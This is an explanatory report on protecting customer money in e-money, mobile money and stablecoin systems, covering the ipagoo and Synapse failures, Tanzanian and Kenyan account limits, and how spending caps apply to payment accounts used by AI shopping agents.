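Ipagoo's administrators asked the courts who should get what was left, and the Court of Appeal answered in *In the Matter of Ipagoo LLP (In Administration)* (2022). The FCA argued that the law created a trust as soon as a customer's money arrived, so customers would own the money and could trace it into other accounts, even if the firm had never set it aside. Otherwise, the FCA said, customers would be unprotected if a firm failed to follow the rules.

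The court disagreed. The regulations define e-money as a claim on the issuer, which sounds more like a debt than ownership. Customers can redeem it at face value but have no right to any gain on the money, and they lose the right to redeem six years after their contract ends. The regulations also let a firm buy insurance instead of setting money aside, and the judges could not see what a trust would then apply to.

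However, the court held that the administrators must top up the customers' pool from ipagoo's other assets until it equals what the firm should have safeguarded. It rejected the argument, made for the other creditors, that customers should come first only for money the firm had actually safeguarded. Customers have a right over the pool that works like a secured claim, and they come ahead of all other creditors. The costs of topping up the pool and paying it out come from the pool.

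Suppose a failed firm owes its customers £4 million but has safeguarded only £1 million. It has £2 million of other assets and owes other creditors £3 million. If customers had priority only over the safeguarded money, they would take that £1 million and split the £2 million equally with the other creditors, since each group would be owed £3 million. Customers would get back £2 million, or 50p in the pound. Under the court's ruling, they receive all £3 million of the firm's assets, or 75p in the pound before costs, and the other creditors get nothing.

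The ruling favours customers, but it does not help them if the firm has already spent everything. Administrators must still work out how much each customer is owed, and the cost of doing so from poor records reduces what customers receive.

### Synapse and two sets of books

Synapse was an American software company that connected financial apps to banks. Users of apps such as Yotta and Juno saw a balance in the app, while their money was supposed to be at one of several partner banks, including Evolve Bank & Trust. Synapse kept a ledger of how much each person had. It filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, and the following month tens of thousands of people lost access to their accounts.

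The banks then found they held less than Synapse's ledger showed. *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, puts the shortfall at between $60 million and $90 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, repeatedly gave a range of $65 million to $95 million, according to Fintech Business Weekly. The CFPB alleged that Synapse did not keep adequate records of where customers' money was or make sure its records matched the banks'. A daily comparison of the two sets of records would have shown the gap while it was still small, and someone could have been required to cover it.

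Because the two sets of books did not match, customers had no simple way to prove what they were owed. Banking Dive reported that one Juno customer, an accountant, had saved roughly $155,000 for a house, but Evolve calculated his balance as $41,000. Another saver, who had about $10,000 in Yotta, told Banking Dive he believed his money was insured because Yotta's website displayed the federal deposit insurer's logo. The insurance did not apply because it pays when a bank fails, and Synapse, the company that failed, was not a bank.

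Customers have recovered the money the banks could find, but not the shortfall. PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion* cites a trustee's report that the banks had paid out the "vast majority" of the $219 million frozen in May 2024. The payments were very uneven, and a couple who had saved about $30,000 received $1, while a saver with $10,000 received nothing.

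The CFPB finances a fund for victims with penalties from other cases. To use it for Synapse's customers, the bureau first had to impose a penalty on Synapse, and a court approved a $1 penalty in September 2025. On 28 November 2025, the CFPB set aside $46,248,291 for the customers. That was almost all of the $47.3 million the fund had held at the end of September, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026). The amount set aside would cover 77% of a $60 million shortfall or 49% of a $95 million one.

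By May 2026, two years after the freeze, customers had received none of this money. The CFPB had not yet begun to accept claims, according to the *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) from the DFPI, California's financial regulator. The DFPI had just fined Yotta $1 million for misleading customers about the risk to their accounts and ordered it to tell them how they might get compensation. Yotta was to send each eligible Californian a statement for May 2024, because eligibility depends on the balance on 17 May 2024.

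### Britain's new safeguarding rules

The FCA found that UK payment firms that became insolvent between the start of 2018 and mid-2023 were missing an average of 65% of their customers' funds. This average covers only failed firms, so it doesn't apply to healthy ones. Customers' final losses may be smaller than the shortfall, because a firm's other assets may cover part of it, as in the ipagoo ruling.

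The FCA published new rules in August 2025, and they took effect on 7 May 2026. As the FCA's *PS25/12* sets out, they apply to authorised payment firms, apart from those that only start payments or display account information, and to e-money firms of any size. Small payment institutions can choose whether to join. Buckingham Capital Consulting lists what a firm must now do and how often:

| How often | What the firm must do |
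|---|---|
| Each reconciliation day | Carry out an internal and an external reconciliation, cover any shortfall, withdraw any excess and record the results |
| Every month | Send the FCA a safeguarding return |
| Every year | Have its safeguarding audited |
| At all times | Keep a "resolution pack" that it can produce within 48 hours |

In the internal reconciliation, the firm uses its own books to compare the amount it should be safeguarding with the amount it is safeguarding. The external reconciliation compares those books with bank statements. Synapse's customers needed the external check, because a firm's books can be internally consistent and still not match the money held at the bank. The duty to withdraw any excess also settles how an issuer gets its money back after putting too much in the trust, which Kenya's regulations leave open.

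The resolution pack contains the documents an administrator needs to start repaying customers, so that nobody has to spend months looking for them. Firms must have an annual audit by a qualified auditor unless they hold less than £100,000 of customers' money. The exemption saves small firms a large cost, but their customers lose an outside check on the books.

These rules would have given the FCA more chances to notice the trouble at ipagoo, which became insolvent about 15 months after it was authorised. An annual audit might have come too late, but the firm would have had to file more than a dozen monthly returns. However, returns depend on the firm's records, and a firm that does not know how much it has safeguarded may report a wrong figure in good faith.

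It is too early to say whether customers of failed firms now get more of their money back, because no firm has been under the rules for a full year. In The Payments Association's *Beyond 7 May*, Humzah Amin, founder of Guardexia, expects patterns to show in the FCA's data by early 2027. Amin also describes how Guavapay went from supervisory concern to formal restrictions and then liquidation within four months. The FCA can evidently act quickly, but closing a firm quickly helps customers only if there is money to repay them.

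A second stage of reform would replace the older safeguarding law with rules closer to those for investment firms. The FCA originally proposed that this stage include a statutory trust, which the court had not found in the existing law. But the FCA has decided to consult again first, according to Linklaters' *FCA confirms tougher safeguarding rules for payments and e-money*. Britain's compensation scheme for failed financial firms still does not directly protect customers' funds.

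### Which checks need accurate customer records

A supervisor can do some of these checks without knowing who the customers are. The trust deed shows who controls the money, the banks can confirm how much they hold, and a list of investments shows how quickly the trust could raise cash. An issuer can pass all three checks even if its customer register is full of mistakes.

The other checks, starting with whether the trust holds enough money, depend on the register. If customers cannot be identified, a deposit insurer cannot pass its payment through to them and an administrator cannot repay them quickly. Each entry must be correct as well as the total. In the earlier example, the theft from a suspense account took money from its owner but left the total correct.

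An account that an AI agent operates needs the same records, but an operator can easily set one up without them. Suppose the operator of a shopping assistant collects 5,000 shillings from each of 1,000 principals and keeps the 5 million in one mobile money account in its own name. The issuer's register then shows a single customer. If the bank holding the float failed, an insurer with a ceiling of 100,000 shillings could treat the operator as the only owner and pay 100,000 in total, or 100 shillings for each principal. If the operator failed, its principals would have to rely on its private ledger, as Yotta's savers had to rely on Synapse's.

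The issuer should therefore record each principal as the owner of their own balance, or receive a daily list of owners and amounts from the operator and check that the amounts add up to the account balance. A court may also freeze the money while the AI agent is in the middle of a purchase, so the record has to show, for each payment, whether the seller had already been paid. Otherwise the seller and the principal could both claim the same 5,000 shillings.

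## Setting balance and flow limits for each class of account

Central banks also set balance and flow limits, because a trust account does not stop a thief who has a subscriber's PIN. The limits are meant to reduce what the thief can take, make money laundering harder, and keep people from using e-money accounts for large savings.

Flow limits do more than balance limits to hinder money laundering. Suppose a criminal has 10 million Kenyan shillings (KES) to move through accounts that can each send 500,000 a day. This would take 20 days with one account or one day with 20 accounts. The criminal can still move the money, but either method leaves a pattern that the issuer can look for. According to Safaricom's *M-PESA Charges*, nobody can pay cash into another customer's M-Pesa account at a shop. This closes an obvious way round the limits, because the money has to pass through the sender's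 own account first.

The balance limit matters more for savings, because a flow limit doesn't restrict money that stays in an account. Central banks that let phone companies hold the public's money under lighter rules than banks face usually want large savings to stay in banks.

The balance limit caps how much money a thief can find in an account, and the daily limit determines how long the thief needs to take it all out. The owner needs that time to notice the theft and have the account frozen.

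### How an issuer applies the limits

The Southern African Development Community, a bloc of 16 countries that includes Tanzania, has written model guidelines for its central banks. The central bank sets the limits, and the issuer must have systems that block any payment above them (SADC, 2024). Blocking a payment is much better than fining someone for it afterwards, because a thief will be gone before the fine can be collected.

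An M-Pesa account can hold up to KES 500,000 and send up to 500,000 a day, with a limit of 250,000 per payment. Suppose a trader has 240,000 in her account, has already sent 300,000 today, and wants to pay a supplier 220,000. She has enough money and the payment is under the 250,000 limit, but it would bring her total for the day to 520,000, so the issuer refuses it. She tries again with 200,000, which is within all her limits, but the issuer has to refuse again because the supplier already holds 350,000 and would end up with 550,000.

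The balance limit therefore also limits how much an account can receive. This helps against theft, because a thief who wants to collect a large sum needs several accounts with room below their limits.

### Tanzania's classes of account

Tanzania's Electronic Money Regulations 2015 set different limits for different classes of account. An account in the first tier, which requires the simplest identity checks, could hold up to 2 million Tanzanian shillings and send up to 1 million a day. Customers who proved their identity more fully could hold up to 5 million and send up to 3 million a day. This approach, called tiering, is based on the idea that an issuer can accept weaker proof of identity if the account can do less harm.

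Under the Regulations, a cash agent may hold TZS 100 million, 50 times as much as a first-tier subscriber, but may not send any of it person to person. The agent needs a large stock of e-money to serve customers who want to make deposits, but has no business reason to make person-to-person transfers. According to *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Tanzania*, a GSMA report, the industry was still discussing limits with the central bank a year before the Regulations, both because of worries about whether cash agents could make a living and because payments to and from businesses were growing.

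Even with the ban on personal transfers, a thief with the PIN to a cash agent's account could move e-money to an accomplice by recording a cash deposit that never happened. But each receiving account can hold only TZS 5 million, so the thief would need 20 empty accounts to receive the full 100 million at once. Cash agents' accounts show that an account can safely hold a lot of money if the rules limit how it can use that money.

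Zambia's central bank instead abolished the limits on cash agents' and companies' accounts in 2020, while keeping tiered limits for individuals, farmers and enterprises (Bank of Zambia, *Revision of Transaction and Balance Limits on E-Money*, 2020). Cash agents therefore don't hit a ceiling on busy days, but a thief with a stolen PIN can empty a shop's account.

In May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Tanzania's central bank raised the amount customers could send each day from TZS 3 million to 5 million (about $2,150), and the balance they could hold from 5 million to 10 million. It wanted fewer people in bank branches, according to The EastAfrican's *BoT moves to reduce cost of loans, raises mobile transactions limit* (2020). Mondaq's *COVID19 Tanzania update on the policy measures* describes the same change. The announcement gave only one pair of new limits for customers and did not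 mention the first tier, so it is unclear whether the lowest limits rose too.

These appear to be the limits still in force, though not every account offers them in full. The money transfer firm WorldRemit allows up to TZS 5 million per transfer to Tanzanian accounts, which matches the 2020 daily limit. But WorldRemit's *Which mobile money accounts can I send to in Tanzania?* lists a maximum balance of 5 million at Tigo Pesa, half of what the central bank permits, and a monthly maximum of 90 million, which is 30 times the old daily limit of 3 million. Either Tigo Pesa kept some of its earlier limits or WorldRemit has not updated its page. The legal maximum only shows how high an issuer may set a limit, so anyone who relies on one should test it on a real account.

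### How long a full account takes to empty

Dividing the balance limit by the daily limit and rounding up gives the number of days a thief, or faulty software with access to the account, would need to empty it.

| Account | Most it can hold | Most it can send in a day | Days to empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, first tier, 2015 | TZS 2 million | TZS 1 million | 2 |
| Tanzania, fuller identity checks, until May 2020 | TZS 5 million | TZS 3 million | 2 |
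| Tanzania, since May 2020 | TZS 10 million | TZS 5 million | 2 |
| Tanzania, cash agent, 2015 | TZS 100 million | Nothing person to person | Never, by personal transfer |
| M-Pesa Kenya, until August 2023 | KES 300,000 | KES 300,000 | 1 |
| M-Pesa Kenya, now | KES 500,000 | KES 500,000 | 1 |

In Kenya, the daily limit does not protect the money already in a full M-Pesa account, because a thief can empty it in a couple of minutes with two transfers of KES 250,000. The limit only matters if more money arrives later that day. For a thief to need five days to empty a full account, the daily limit would have to be KES 100,000.

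After Tanzania raised its limits in 2020, a thief still needed two days to empty a full account, but could take TZS 5 million on the first day, up from 3 million. The most an owner can lose is the smaller of *B* and *n* × *D*, where *B* is the balance, *D* is the daily limit and *n* is the number of days on which the thief can send money before the owner has the account frozen. An owner with TZS 10 million who has the account frozen on the first day keeps at least 5 million. An M-Pesa subscriber with KES 500,000 could lose all of it in that time, because the daily limit is no lower than the balance.

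If an issuer resets its daily count at midnight, a thief can empty a first-tier account in ten minutes instead of two days, by sending TZS 1 million at 11:55 p.m. and another million at 12:05 a.m. The issuer can prevent this by counting everything sent in the previous 24 hours. The thief then has to wait until the following night to send the second million, which gives the owner a whole day to notice the first payment.

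The formula also assumes that no money comes in. A shop that takes in KES 500,000 every day could lose that amount every day until somebody noticed, so its total loss could be many times the balance limit. Only a limit on payments out over a longer period, or a limit on payments in, would cap the total loss.

### Kenya's limits and why they rose

Regulation 43 of Kenya's 2014 Regulations, as printed in the Kenya Gazette, set a maximum of KES 70,000 per payment and an "aggregate monthly load limit" of KES 1 million, which caps the total e-money that may enter an account in a calendar month. The central bank can change both limits and approve higher ones for particular categories of issuer.

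A load limit controls spending indirectly, since an account can't send more than it started with plus what came in. With an opening balance of KES 500,000 and a monthly load limit of 1 million, an account could send at most 1.5 million in a month. Today's daily limit alone would allow 15 million over 30 days. But a load limit is a poor way to restrict savings, since a subscriber who paid in KES 1 million every month and spent nothing would have 12 million after a year. Regulation 43 sets neither a maximum balance nor a daily limit, so those have to come from the central bank's approvals for each service.

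M-Pesa's balance limit has risen tenfold, from KES 50,000 in 2007 to 500,000. The increase is smaller than it looks because the shilling has lost value. In dollars, the limit went from about $730 in 2007 to about $3,400 in 2023, less than five times as much. The main changes since 2014 were:

| When | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| During the pandemic | Per payment, from KES 70,000 to 150,000; per day, from 140,000 to 300,000 | Trade and essential purchases |
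| August 2023 | Balance and daily limit, both from KES 300,000 to 500,000 | Support for small businesses |
| September 2023 | Per payment, from KES 150,000 to 250,000 | Paying suppliers and staff |

Techweez's *Here are Airtel Money transaction charges for 2022* (2022) lists the pandemic figures for Airtel Money, M-Pesa's smaller rival. The reason for the increase is the one that GSMA's *Mobile money recommendations to central banks in response to COVID 19* (2020) gave for many countries: customers needed to buy essentials such as medicine, and higher limits encouraged small firms to accept mobile money.

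In 2023, M-Pesa raised its balance and daily limits and Airtel Money matched them a day later, as TechCabal's *After M-PESA, Airtel Money increases wallet limit to $3,400* (2023) reported. Airtel agreed its new limits with the central bank and describes them in *Tarrif Charges* as support for small and very small businesses. The head of Airtel Money Kenya said the higher limit per payment would help firms pay suppliers and employees, according to Business Today's *Airtel Money Reviews Per Transaction Limit To a New High*.

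All of these reasons concern people who want to pay more, and none is a finding that theft or money laundering had become less of a danger. The increases may still have been justified, since rising prices alone would have tightened a fixed limit every year. But this pattern suggests that a limit meant to contain losses will tend to grow with the business of its heaviest users. A subscriber who never sends more than KES 5,000 gets the same KES 500,000 daily limit as a wholesaler, and the part she never uses benefits only someone who steals her PIN. Issuers could avoid this by letting subscribers set lower limits for themselves and making them wait a day before raising them again.

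### Capping the issuer as well as the account

Limits on individual accounts do not limit the total an issuer owes its customers. If a million subscribers each held KES 500,000, the issuer would owe them KES 500 billion. Kenya does cap the total for small e-money issuers, at KES 100 million, and also limits each payment to KES 20,000. The central bank may exempt these issuers from regulation 43, so a small issuer might have no monthly load limit.

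The firm has to enforce the cap on total liabilities when it issues e-money. Suppose a small issuer with a cap of KES 100 million owes KES 99.9 million, and a customer wants to pay in KES 200,000. The issuer can accept half and must refuse the rest until somebody redeems e-money. Customers can still pay each other, because those payments leave the total unchanged. At an average balance of KES 5,000, the firm would have room for 20,000 customers.

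The cap on total balances means that customers as a group can't lose more than KES 100 million of existing balances, even if something affects every account at once, such as a software fault at the issuer or the issuer's collapse. A thief who controlled every account would also need at least 5,000 payments to move that much, which should give the issuer a chance to notice. The cap justifies the lighter rules on custody, since Kenya can let a small issuer go without a trust when the most its customers can lose is fixed in advance.

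Supervision of the cap is fairly loose. Within ten working days of the end of each month, a small issuer must report the total outstanding on the month's last day, the number of accounts, the volume and value of payments, and any fraud. A firm that owed KES 130 million in the middle of the month and KES 95 million at the end would appear to have complied.

### Several accounts, small firms and fraud

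Tanzania had about 76.5 million mobile money accounts at six providers in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania*. The 2022 census counted fewer than 62 million people, including children, so many people must have more than one account. It is unclear how many, because some accounts belong to businesses and others are probably idle.

If the limits apply separately at each provider, a person with an account at all six can hold TZS 60 million and send 30 million a day. This badly weakens the limits as a control on money laundering and large savings. An issuer can add up a customer's accounts with it, but does not see what the customer holds elsewhere. Only a central bank, or all the issuers using a shared register, could apply one limit to each person.

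Having several accounts can help protect a subscriber against theft. A thief who learns one PIN can take only that account's balance, and she can keep most of her money in an account she rarely uses. This protection disappears if she uses the same PIN for every account or gives one person or program access to all of them.

Limits affect small firms mostly by delaying their payments. A Kenyan business with 30 employees who each earn KES 20,000 a month has a payroll of KES 600,000. It can't pay everyone from one M-Pesa account on the same day, and under the limit before August 2023 it would have needed to start two separate days with a full account. Fees matter much less. Sending KES 250,000 in one payment costs KES 108 at Safaricom's tariff, and splitting it in two costs KES 216, an extra 0.04% of the amount sent.

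It is difficult to tell what the higher limits did to fraud losses. People were using mobile money more often and for larger payments, so losses might have grown even if the limits had stayed the same. A better measure would be how many thefts ended because the thief reached a limit, and how much money was then left in the account. Issuers could work out both from their records of refused payments.

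Subscriber limits also don't prevent some thefts. In 2012, thieves took money from MTN Uganda's own suspense account. A limit on what each subscriber can send would have helped only once the thieves moved the money through ordinary accounts.

### Do limits exclude people?

The main objection to limits is that they hurt the people mobile money is meant to serve. Someone with a bank account can use it for payments that are too large for the phone, but only 9% of Tanzanian adults had a bank account in 2009, according to GSMA. A farmer who sells the whole harvest in one week may exceed the daily limit that week and use hardly any of it for the rest of the year. If the buyer can't send the full price by phone, the farmer has to take cash, which is easier to steal and harder for the police to trace.

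The objection has become stronger in Tanzania. *Tanzania mandates digital payments for key transactions* (Giliard, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government made digital payment compulsory for a wide range of transactions, partly to close loopholes for money laundering. Before that, a buyer who reached a limit could pay in cash instead. Where the new rule applies, a person without a bank account who owes TZS 8 million may have to pay in two parts on different days. In such cases the two policies against money laundering conflict, because the limits keep large sums out of mobile money while the new rule keeps them out of cash.

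Regulators usually set limits in tiers, so a person can open a basic account straight away and get higher limits after providing more documents. Without tiers, a regulator has to choose between demanding full identification from everyone, which shuts out people without papers, and letting unidentified people move large sums. SADC's guidelines follow the same principle, which comes from international rules on money laundering that allow simpler checks where the risk is low. Tanzania also required people to register their SIM cards, so even a basic account has a name attached.

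This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't help a trader who has a busy stall and no identity card, because her limit depends on her documents rather than on how much her trade requires. Zambia's separate limits for farmers and enterprises address this more directly because they are based on what the customer uses the money for. They also require someone to check that customers who claim to be farmers really are.

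Tiering limits by identity is less useful against theft or mistakes. Knowing who owns an account helps the police if the owner commits a crime, but when the owner is the victim, the higher limit that comes with better identification only lets a thief take more. To protect her from theft and mistakes, the limit should depend on what she normally spends and how much she could afford to lose.

### Holding limits for the digital euro and UK stablecoins

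Central banks in richer countries have proposed balance limits for a different reason. The digital euro would be electronic money backed by a claim on the central bank. Because the central bank could not fail as a commercial bank can, savers might move their money into digital euros during a crisis and leave banks short of the deposits they use to make loans. The European Central Bank has studied limits of up to €3,000 per person but has not fixed the figure.

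European Union governments agreed their negotiating position on the digital euro in December 2025. It would let the central bank set the holding limit, up to a ceiling approved by the governments and reviewed at least every two years. The European Parliament also has to agree to the law. In October 2025, the central bank planned to be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if the law passed in 2026.

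In November 2025 the Bank of England proposed limits on how much of a systemic stablecoin anyone could hold. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, and it is systemic if so many people pay with it that its failure could threaten the financial system. Individuals could hold up to £20,000 of each coin and businesses up to £10 million, with exemptions for firms that need more. The Bank said the limits would be temporary and that it intended to remove them once the movement of money out of bank deposits no longer threatened lending.

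The British limit applies to each coin, so a person could hold £60,000 across three different stablecoins, much as a Tanzanian can hold more by having accounts at several providers. It is also harder to enforce than a limit on a phone account, because people can keep stablecoins in wallets they control, and the issuer may not know who owns a wallet or whether two wallets belong to the same person.

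Under the digital euro's design, users could link their digital euro account to a bank account so that the holding limit wouldn't interfere with payments. If a user held €200 and wanted to buy a €900 washing machine, the system would draw the missing €700 from her bank account and complete the purchase. If she received more than she was allowed to hold, the excess would go to her bank account. Shops could accept digital euros but not hold them, so everything they received would go straight to their bank accounts.

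This protects banks well because the money returns to them. But a balance limit doesn't restrain spending if the account refills automatically. Under a €3,000 holding limit, someone could still spend €10,000 if the linked bank account had enough in it.

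## Choosing where the AI agent's money is held

A spending limit on an AI agent is much weaker than it looks if the agent can also draw on funds linked to the account it pays from. In late 2026, the main ways to give an agent access to money are a restricted card number, a signed permission to use an existing account, an account with its own balance, and a stablecoin wallet.

Suppose the owner of a café in Chicago asks her AI agent to buy a $40 report on coffee prices. The business has $3,000 in the bank and $5,000 of unused credit on a card. She is willing to let the agent spend up to $100 this month.

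### A restricted card number

Some card networks have announced schemes that replace card details with a token, a substitute number that an AI agent can use for a single purpose. The cardholder can set spending and usage controls on the token, according to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

The café owner asks for a token good for one purchase of up to $50 before Friday, and her AI agent enters it at the seller's checkout. The card network matches the token to her real card and sends the payment request to her bank, which approves the $40 purchase. Neither the agent nor the seller needs the real card number, so a thief who copies the token can do little with it.

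No money leaves the owner's account until the agent buys something. If she uses a debit card, the $40 comes from her bank account, where deposit insurance protects her money if the bank fails. If she uses a credit card, the bank lends her the $40, so nobody is holding money for her. If the report never arrives, she can ask the seller for a refund or her bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller through the card network's dispute process.

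The owner sets the $50 limit, and the network or the bank enforces it. The card's own limit is 100 times higher. If the owner types 5,000 instead of 50, or a fault lets the operator's software keep requesting new tokens, the agent can spend everything the card allows. Card payments can also settle for more than the bank first approved, as when a restaurant adds a tip, so spending can slightly exceed a limit that applies only to approvals.

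Antom, the merchant payments arm of the Chinese-founded Ant International, has been piloting tokens with Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce, according to FX News Group's *Ant International's Antom launches agentic payment solution*. Antom's service also covers purchases that customers approve in advance within a spending limit, according to Finextra. Thailand Business News' *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026) reports that the two companies announced further progress in November 2026, mainly on how shoppers and businesses can verify an AI agent's identity and authorisation.

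### A signed mandate

A mandate is a recorded statement of what an AI agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The best-known mandate scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025. Ant, a launch partner, called it an "open rulebook" for payments that AI agents make with their users' authorisation, according to FF News.

AP2's mandates carry a cryptographic signature, so anyone can check who approved the text and whether it has changed since. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that the mandates record the user's initial instructions and the final approval of a specific purchase. The café owner might sign an instruction to buy one report on coffee prices for at most $50 by Friday. Her AI agent finds the report and presents the mandate with the $40 order. The payment provider checks that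 the order fits the mandate, then charges her card or bank account.

A mandate holds no money, so the account behind it determines who looks after the money, whether the owner can overspend on credit and whether she can get a payment back. The owner sets the limit in the mandate, but someone else has to enforce it by refusing any order that exceeds it.

That person or program also needs to record each use of a mandate. If the agent presents a $50 mandate twice, with a $40 order each time, the signature is genuine and the order fits the wording both times. Unless the provider has recorded the first use, the owner pays $80 for two copies. Signed mandates should help her prove afterwards what she agreed to, although Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have not yet tested them.

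Ant has its own protocol for phone wallets, the Agentic Mobile Protocol (AMP). The company published the code in September 2026 so that others could adopt it, according to China Economic Review's *Ant to let AI agents shop via digital wallets* (2026). By October, 17 institutions had joined, ten of them digital wallets, according to 中金在线's *Forrester：蚂蚁国际全栈AI产品 支付撬动智能体商业* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese financial site. The 1.5 billion figure in these announcements is the number of accounts at the connected wallets, and most account holders may never have let an AI agent pay for anything.

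CFOtech Asia reports that AMP's users can revoke or change an agent's permission. Ant also offers its payment partners a money-back guarantee if someone takes over an account, but a customer would have to check whether her wallet passes the benefit on to her.

### An account with its own balance

The café owner could instead move $100 into an account that only her AI agent uses. When the agent orders the report, the provider checks the balance, pays the seller $40 and leaves $60. The agent could buy the report again by mistake, but the remaining $20 would not cover a third purchase. Freshfields calls such accounts pre-funded "AI wallets" and says they let an agent act "within a capped budget" without approval of each payment.

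Ant's Account for Agent, launched in September 2026, is a business account that an AI agent can hold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), the provider verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can intervene. The account also links the agent's identity, authorisation, actions and payments in one record.

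These controls can work with or without prefunding. Before relying on the account as a cap, the café owner should get written answers about which company holds her balance, under which licence, and whether the account can draw on credit or refill automatically. She should ask about credit because Ant also has a business that lends to small firms. If a British e-money firm held the balance, Britain's new safeguarding rules would apply, whereas a bank deposit would be insured.

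Ant also promises to cover 100% of losses when somebody tricks an AI agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. This is more generous than an ordinary refund policy, but the owner must first lose the money and then show that the promise applies. A cap blocks any payment that exceeds it, whatever the cause. If the seller's page froze and the agent paid twice, for example, it may not be clear that anybody tricked the agent or that it misread an instruction.

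Account providers also need to decide what their limits apply to. Ant's system can settle payments as small as $0.000001 between AI agents, so an agent could spend $40 in 40 million tiny payments. A limit on each payment wouldn't prevent this, so the provider has to limit the running total.

### A stablecoin wallet

The fourth option is a wallet of stablecoins, typically USDC, which the American company Circle issues and backs with dollars. An AI agent can spend them through x402, a payment method that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed for the web. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a little-used code that a web server can send in reply to a request. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes five steps, which would work like this for the coffee report:

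1. The AI agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with the 402 code, the price of $40 and the address to pay.
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches an authorisation to pay $40.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles the payment for the seller, checks the authorisation and moves $40 of stablecoins to the seller.
5. The server sends the report with a confirmation of payment.

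The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller, a card form or a password. Coinbase's *How x402 works* presents this as a way for services to charge for each request without separate billing. It suits software that buys data in very small amounts, but it leaves little time to reconsider a payment. If the connection drops after the fourth step, the owner has paid without receiving the report, and the agent may pay again if it starts over.

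She probably couldn't force a refund. *Coinbase X402 Explained*, a post by ATXP, which sells payment tools for AI agents, describes x402 settlement as "cryptographic and final". The seller can choose to return the money, but there is no bank to order a chargeback.

Whoever has the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises payments, controls the wallet. A custodian, such as an exchange, can keep the key and pay on the customer's instructions, much as a mobile money issuer does. In a self-held wallet, the owner or her software has the key and can pay without a firm's approval. Coinbase's service accepts payments from its own wallets and from others. The balance cannot fall below zero in either a custodial or a self-held wallet, so the café owner's agent cannot spend on credit.

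Coinbase reports that its platform has processed more than 100 million x402 payments, but this count doesn't establish their total value. 100 million payments would total $100,000 at $0.001 each, the price in ATXP's example, and $4 billion at $40 each.

| | Card token | Signed mandate | Prefunded account | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a separate balance? | No, unless the card is prepaid | No | Yes | Yes |
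| Who holds the money? | The owner's bank, or nobody if she pays on credit | Whoever runs the account behind it | The account provider | The coin's issuer holds the dollars; a custodian or the owner holds the key |
| Which custody rules apply? | Bank rules and deposit insurance | Those of the account behind it | E-money or bank rules, depending on the licence | Reserve rules for the dollars, and separate rules for any custodian |
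| Is there credit behind it? | Yes on a credit card, perhaps an overdraft on a debit card | Depends on the account | No, unless the provider adds it | No |
| Who sets the limit? | The owner | The owner | The owner, within the provider's rules | The owner or her developer |
| Who enforces it? | The card network or bank | Whoever checks the mandate | The provider | The custodian or the wallet's software |
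| Can the owner reverse a payment? | Often, by refund or chargeback | Depends on the account | By refund or under the provider's terms | Only if the seller agrees |

### How stablecoin reserves resemble a mobile money float

A stablecoin issuer does nearly the same job as a mobile money issuer, and lawmakers have written similar rules for it. The main American law is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. It treats a coin tied to a single currency as a form of e-money and allows only banks and licensed e-money firms to issue one.

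| | Kenyan e-money | GENIUS Act | MiCA, single-currency coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing | At least equal to customers' balances | At least equal to the coins outstanding | Equal to the money received for the coins |
| Where the money may sit | Banks and government securities | Cash, bank deposits, US government debt with up to 93 days left, and a few similar assets | At least 30% in separate bank accounts, the rest in safe, liquid assets |
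| Who gets the income | Public or charitable purposes | The issuer, which may not pay interest to holders | The issuer, which may not pay interest to holders |
| Protection if the issuer fails | Trust | Holders come first in bankruptcy | Separation from the issuer's other creditors |

The main difference is who gets the income. Unlike a Kenyan issuer, a stablecoin issuer earns more if its reserves earn more, so stablecoin rules have to rely more on lists of permitted assets to limit risk. The GENIUS Act's 93-day maturity limit helps because the price of a government bill with three months left barely moves when interest rates change.

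Fully backed money is still at risk if a bank holding the reserves fails. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it held about $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion in reserves behind Circle's stablecoin, USDC. The coin briefly traded below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Kenya's rule that no bank may hold more than 25% of a large trust would have allowed this deposit, which was only about 8% of the reserves.

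Reserve rules also apply only to the issuer. If a custodian holds coins for 1,000 café owners and loses track of which coins belong to whom, the owners could face the same trouble as Synapse's customers, even if all the dollars behind the coins are still there. A careful buyer therefore needs to check both the issuer's reserves and the custodian's records.

Neither law sets a general limit on how much one person may hold or send, but MiCA limits how widely people can use coins tied to foreign currencies. An issuer must stop issuing a dollar coin if its use as a means of exchange in a single currency area averages more than a million payments and €200 million a day. This is closer to Kenya's cap on the total a small issuer may owe than to Kenya's limits on subscribers.

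### Why a self-held wallet escapes the issuer's limits

M-Pesa can refuse a payment that would take a subscriber's balance over KES 500,000 because Safaricom keeps the accounts and knows who owns each one. Stablecoin balances are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Circle can freeze the USDC in a wallet, for instance under a court order, but it does not set balance or daily limits for each holder. A limit per wallet would be easy to avoid because anyone, including an AI agent, can quickly create another wallet for free.

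This makes self-held wallets convenient for experiments. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software will first trade on its own in blockchain markets (decentralised finance), because it can use a wallet there without a bank's identity checks and account opening. Gong does not treat this easier access as evidence that these markets are safer.

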